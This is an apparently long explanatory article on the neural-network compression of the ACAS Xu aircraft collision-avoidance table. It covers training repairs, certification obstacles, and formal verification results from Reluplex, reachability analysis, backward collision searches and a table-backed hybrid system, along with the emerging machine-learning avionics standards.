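Suppose both aircraft fly at 600 feet per second in opposite directions, 20,000 feet apart. If the intruder is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to one side of the ownship's nose, they will pass about 2,000 feet apart after 17 seconds, so the penalty applies. At 0.3 radians, they will pass about 5,900 feet apart, so the penalty does not apply. With the cliff removed from the training data, the networks fitted the rest of the table better, and the NMAC probability fell to 1.564 × 10⁻⁴.

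Reversals were still much too common because the asymmetric loss had widened the gaps between scores. This made the networks resistant to online costs, the adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight.

In the invented example below, the previous advisory was a strong left turn and the online cost lowers the COC score by 0.5.

| | COC | Strong left | Chosen advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −2.0 | −2.3 | COC |
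| Table with online cost | −2.5 | −2.3 | Strong left |
| Network | −1.8 | −2.6 | COC |
| Network with online cost | −2.3 | −2.6 | COC |

Before the adjustment, the network and the table agree that COC is the best advisory. The network scores COC too high and the strong left turn too low, and the loss treats both errors as harmless because COC is the best advisory. But the errors widen the gap between the two scores from 0.3 to 0.8, which an adjustment of 0.5 is too small to close. The network ends the turn early, and the system may have to alert again a few seconds later, perhaps in the other direction.

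Once training accounted for the online costs, the loss function would treat the strong left turn in this example as the advisory to preserve and apply the heavier penalty to both errors.

### What remained after the repairs

The final networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the revised table. By the same rough calculation as before, chance could easily produce this 1.4% difference. The networks were therefore about as safe as the table in these simulations, and the 18% advantage from 2016 did not reappear. The networks also gave 3% fewer alerts and 17% fewer splits, but 16% more reversals. Each repair brought all four measures closer to the table's, as one would expect from a more faithful copy.

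The 2018 paper includes one demonstration with ten aircraft, all using the networks. They flew for 80 seconds from random starting positions and never came within 5,564 feet of each other, although a few had to reverse their turns. This shows that adding up the networks' scores for several intruders can work, but a single run gives little idea of how often it would fail.

Julian and colleagues do not report a policy error for the 45 networks. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks with their own tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the states where the table gives COC but only 57–70% of those where it gives a turn, whereas the large 2016 network preserved 90–94% of turn advisories. However, Boniol's tables have ten values of τ and about 90 million states for each previous advisory, compared with 24 million in the 2016 table, so the networks cannot have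 been trained on them. The low figures therefore reflect both network errors and differences between two generations of tables.

A later project shows more clearly how much accuracy small networks can lose. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues compressed an early table for ACAS sXu, a version of the system for small drones. The table had 121 million states, about as many as the 2016 ACAS Xu table. Their 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 units, took up 792 kB in total, a third of the space of the 2016 network. They matched the table's best advisory in 94.4% of states, a policy error of 5.6%.

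## Why is a neural network version hard to certify, and what have later checks found?

Julian and colleagues compressed the score table so that ACAS Xu could run on aircraft computers that already had approval, but the network would also need approval. In the 2016 paper, they mentioned "significant certification concerns" in one sentence but did not analyse them. Two years later, they added that simulations can check millions of states but cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and they called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics unprecedented.

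### What certification asks for

Manufacturers usually show that a product is safe by following standards that the authorities accept as a means of compliance. According to *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, they have to document their test results, their assumptions and the reasons for their design decisions. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to show that the tests exercise all the code.

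A neural network does not fit this process well. Its code only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a few inputs can run every line. Such tests show little about the network's behaviour, which depends on its weights, and engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. Changing a few weights can also affect distant parts of the input space. When Julian and colleagues pruned their network, the advisories changed in scattered places throughout the input space, because the early layers influence every score.

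Engineers can check every one of the table's 600 million scores, even though nobody wrote those by hand either. They can also correct one score without disturbing the rest, because each affects only a small region. The network computes its answer for each combination of distances, angles and speeds, and there are far too many combinations to test one by one.

The aviation industry has recognised that existing standards cannot be reliably used for machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) analyses why this is so and what a new standard would have to cover.

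### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

An alternative to testing is to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in some region. *Reluplex*, which Julian and Kochenderfer co-wrote, presents an algorithm that searches for an input that breaks the rule. Any such input gives engineers a specific error to examine, and the rule is proved if the search rules out every possibility.

Most of a network consists of linear equations, which a standard method called simplex can solve. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It allows the two to be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time.

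The paper demonstrates this on a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, which receive x and −x. The output is the sum of what the units pass on. To find out whether an x between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5, the algorithm starts with every variable at zero:

1. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output no longer equals the sum of the two units, so the algorithm raises what the first unit passes on to 0.5.
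3. The first unit now receives 0 but passes on 0.5, so the algorithm raises what it receives to 0.5.
4. The first unit receives x, so x must be 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and passes on 0, and everything is consistent.

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5. In larger networks, the repairs can repeat without reaching an answer. After five repairs to the same unit, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, one in which the unit passes its input on and one in which it outputs zero. The unit is linear in each case. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, choosing a case for about a tenth of the units often determined the case for the rest.

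They applied Reluplex to the later array of 45 small networks, not the single network of 2016. One of their rules is that the system must not advise COC when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. In full, it covers these inputs:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- intruder within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the ownship's nose
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on
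- ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder speed of at least 960

Reluplex searched this region for an input where COC had the best score. It found none in any of the 42 networks tested, taking about 11 minutes per network on average. The test left out three networks for which COC is reasonable because the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft would stay at different heights for at least a minute.

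The ten rules had mixed results:

| Rule | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COC scores well enough when a much slower intruder is far away | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| COC is never the worst advisory in that situation | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| No COC when an intruder is close and head-on | 42 | Proved |
| No COC when a slower intruder is close ahead, flying the same way | 42 | Proved |
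| Strong right when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| COC when an intruder is far away (two rules) | 1 each | Proved |
| Strong left for a nearby intruder, even after weak right | 1 | Proved |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time |
| Only COC or weak left when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left | 1 | Refuted |

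Katz and his colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank COC last even when the intruder is far away. The last rule's failure was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table's. There had already been signs of it in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

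Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, to save time. Its developers monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this does not strictly guarantee that the proofs are correct.

### Why a correct answer can come too late

Open-loop checks like these examine a network's answer to a single input, so they do not show whether the aircraft will stay apart. In the head-on rule above, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC is unavoidable even though the network obeys the rule.

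A closed-loop check follows the aircraft's whole path as the network issues one advisory after another. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer developed such a check and applied it to HorizontalCAS, a simplified public system modelled on an early ACAS Xu. They divided the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, the verification tool ReluVal found every advisory the networks might give anywhere inside it.

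The check starts with every cell that an intruder could occupy 80 seconds before vertical separation is lost. It computes which cells the intruder could reach one second later under each possible advisory, then repeats the step. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no NMAC, the system is also safe at all later times.

HorizontalCAS passed with a guaranteed separation of 1,046 feet, but under narrow conditions. The ownship always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the ownship turned at exactly the advised rate, and the intruder flew straight. Allowing the turn rates to vary slightly made an NMAC reachable. After Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerting and retrained the networks, the guarantee held for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but the system issued more alerts.

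They could not prove safety when both aircraft had the same speed, or when position measurements could be wrong by 5% of the distance. These failures do not show that the system is dangerous, because the method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, and so may include paths that no aircraft would follow.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tested the actual 45 ACAS Xu networks across their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favored the system, so sensor noise or a slow pilot could not explain a failure.

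Instead of following every possible encounter forward, they started from the collisions. They divided all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes that a particular advisory led to the collision, and calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
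2. It rounds those earlier states to a grid and runs the networks on them.
3. It discards the states in which the networks would have given a different advisory.
4. It repeats the process from the remaining states, one second further back each time.

If no states remain, that collision cannot happen. If the algorithm traces back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision. This path applies to a version of the system with rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

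The search usually found a real collision path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Distance at the end (ft) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The network turned the ownship back into the intruder's path |
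| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The network kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most troubling. The intruder was coming from behind, and the ownship was already moving out of its way. If the ownship had kept flying straight, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, by the closest-approach formula that Julian and colleagues used for the COC penalty. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce total collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

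Most of the failures they found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they tried restricting the ownship's speed. It took them 32 minutes to prove the system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000, they found another collision (the third in the table). The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. It also excludes most speeds drones would fly at, since its lower limit of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots.

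Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at a constant shared height and found about 17 collisions per batch. The ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, whereas the backward search found a same-height collision at 882. When the aircraft were approaching each other's height, simulation found only about seven collisions in 150 million encounters. These rates do not apply to real traffic, because the simulations gave every combination of speeds and angles equal weight.

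### Did compression cause the collisions?

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show that the original table would have avoided these collisions. The table balances safety against the number of alerts, so it is not guaranteed to prevent every collision either. In simulated traffic, it was about as safe as the final networks.

The individual cases support different conclusions. In the first, the ownship ran out of time to avoid the intruder because the system ignored intruders beyond 60,760 feet. Bak and Tran took that limit from the range of the networks' training data, so the table probably has it too.

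The fourth case looks more like a fault of the network. The advisory switched just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", so a table should give them the same scores. A network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its input range and may score them differently. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

Someone with access to the original table could run the same search on it, at the same speeds, because the search only needs to run the system on rounded states. If the table avoided the collisions, compression would be the cause.

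### Making the table the requirement

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treated the tables as the requirement because authorities had already accepted them as part of the ACAS Xu standard. They set out to prove that the network gives the same advisories as the tables. Where it does not, the aircraft uses the tables instead.

The cut points of the table divide the input space into boxes. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same best advisory in the table, so the network must give that advisory everywhere inside the box. If the corners differ, the network may give any of their best advisories. For example, if the best advisory is COC at some corners and weak left at the others, the network may give either, but not strong right.

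A tool called DeepPoly first checked every box, in about 15 minutes per set of networks. Like the 2019 closed-loop method, it overestimates what a network might do, so it can prove that a box is correct but not that it is wrong. Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly could not prove correct. The aircraft stores a list of the boxes that fail. At each step, it checks whether the current state is in one of them and, if it is, uses a saved extract of the table as a "safety net".

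| Networks | Storage for failed boxes | Implied number of failed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Public networks from *Reluplex* | 974 kB | about 40,000 (13%) |
| New networks, equal layers of 50 units | 4.1 kB | about 170 (0.06%) |
| New networks, layers shrinking from 128 units | 4.0 kB | about 170 (0.06%) |

The last column is based on 24 bytes per box, and the percentages are shares of the 304,000 boxes tested. As in the comparison by Boniol and colleagues, some of the public networks' failures are probably due to later changes to the table.

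The test also covered only aircraft at the same height with fixed speeds, 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. Damour's team argued that this is usually the worst case, because the advisories are similar at lower speeds. However, most of the collisions Bak and Tran found involved very unequal speeds. Covering all speeds would take about 37 million boxes, 121 times as many. If the computing time grew in proportion, the slow part of the check would take eight to ten months on the same equipment, though several computers could share the work.

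Damour and colleagues put the memory needed for the earlier networks at 150 MB, down from 4 GB for the tables. The 150 MB figure is probably a mistake. The papers that introduced the networks give 2.4 MB for the single network and less than 3 MB for all 45. Slides by two of Damour's co-authors give similar figures, with 2.4 MB in Claviere's *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (2020) and 3 MB in Pagetti (2023).

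The hybrid system can be no safer than its table, because even a perfect copy will lead to a collision in any encounter where the table does. Departing from the table does not necessarily make the system less safe, since the 2016 network had fewer near mid-air collisions than its table in simulation. But fidelity to the table has a practical advantage for certification, because engineers can check it one box at a time, without modelling how pilots and intruders behave. The check compares only the best advisories, so it does not guarantee the right choice when ACAS Xu adds up scores across several intruders or uncertain states.

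### Where the standards stand

The ACAS Xu standard still uses lookup tables. A manufacturer that wanted to replace them with neural networks would need an accepted way to show that the networks are safe. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019. The planned standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development of aircraft systems that use machine learning.

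At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE lists several companion documents as drafts, including one on information security due at the end of 2026 and a volume of supporting information for ED-324 due in June 2027. After publication, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency would still have to accept the standard as a means of compliance before it became a route to approval.

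Several members of Damour's team applied a draft of the standard to ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. They showed how a manufacturer might argue, step by step, that a network meets the draft's objectives, and warned that parts of the argument might have to change once the standard was final.

Researchers also continue to use the public ACAS Xu networks as a test case. Boniol and colleagues used them in a 2026 comparison with decision diagrams, and Boniol is using them in doctoral work titled *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu*.
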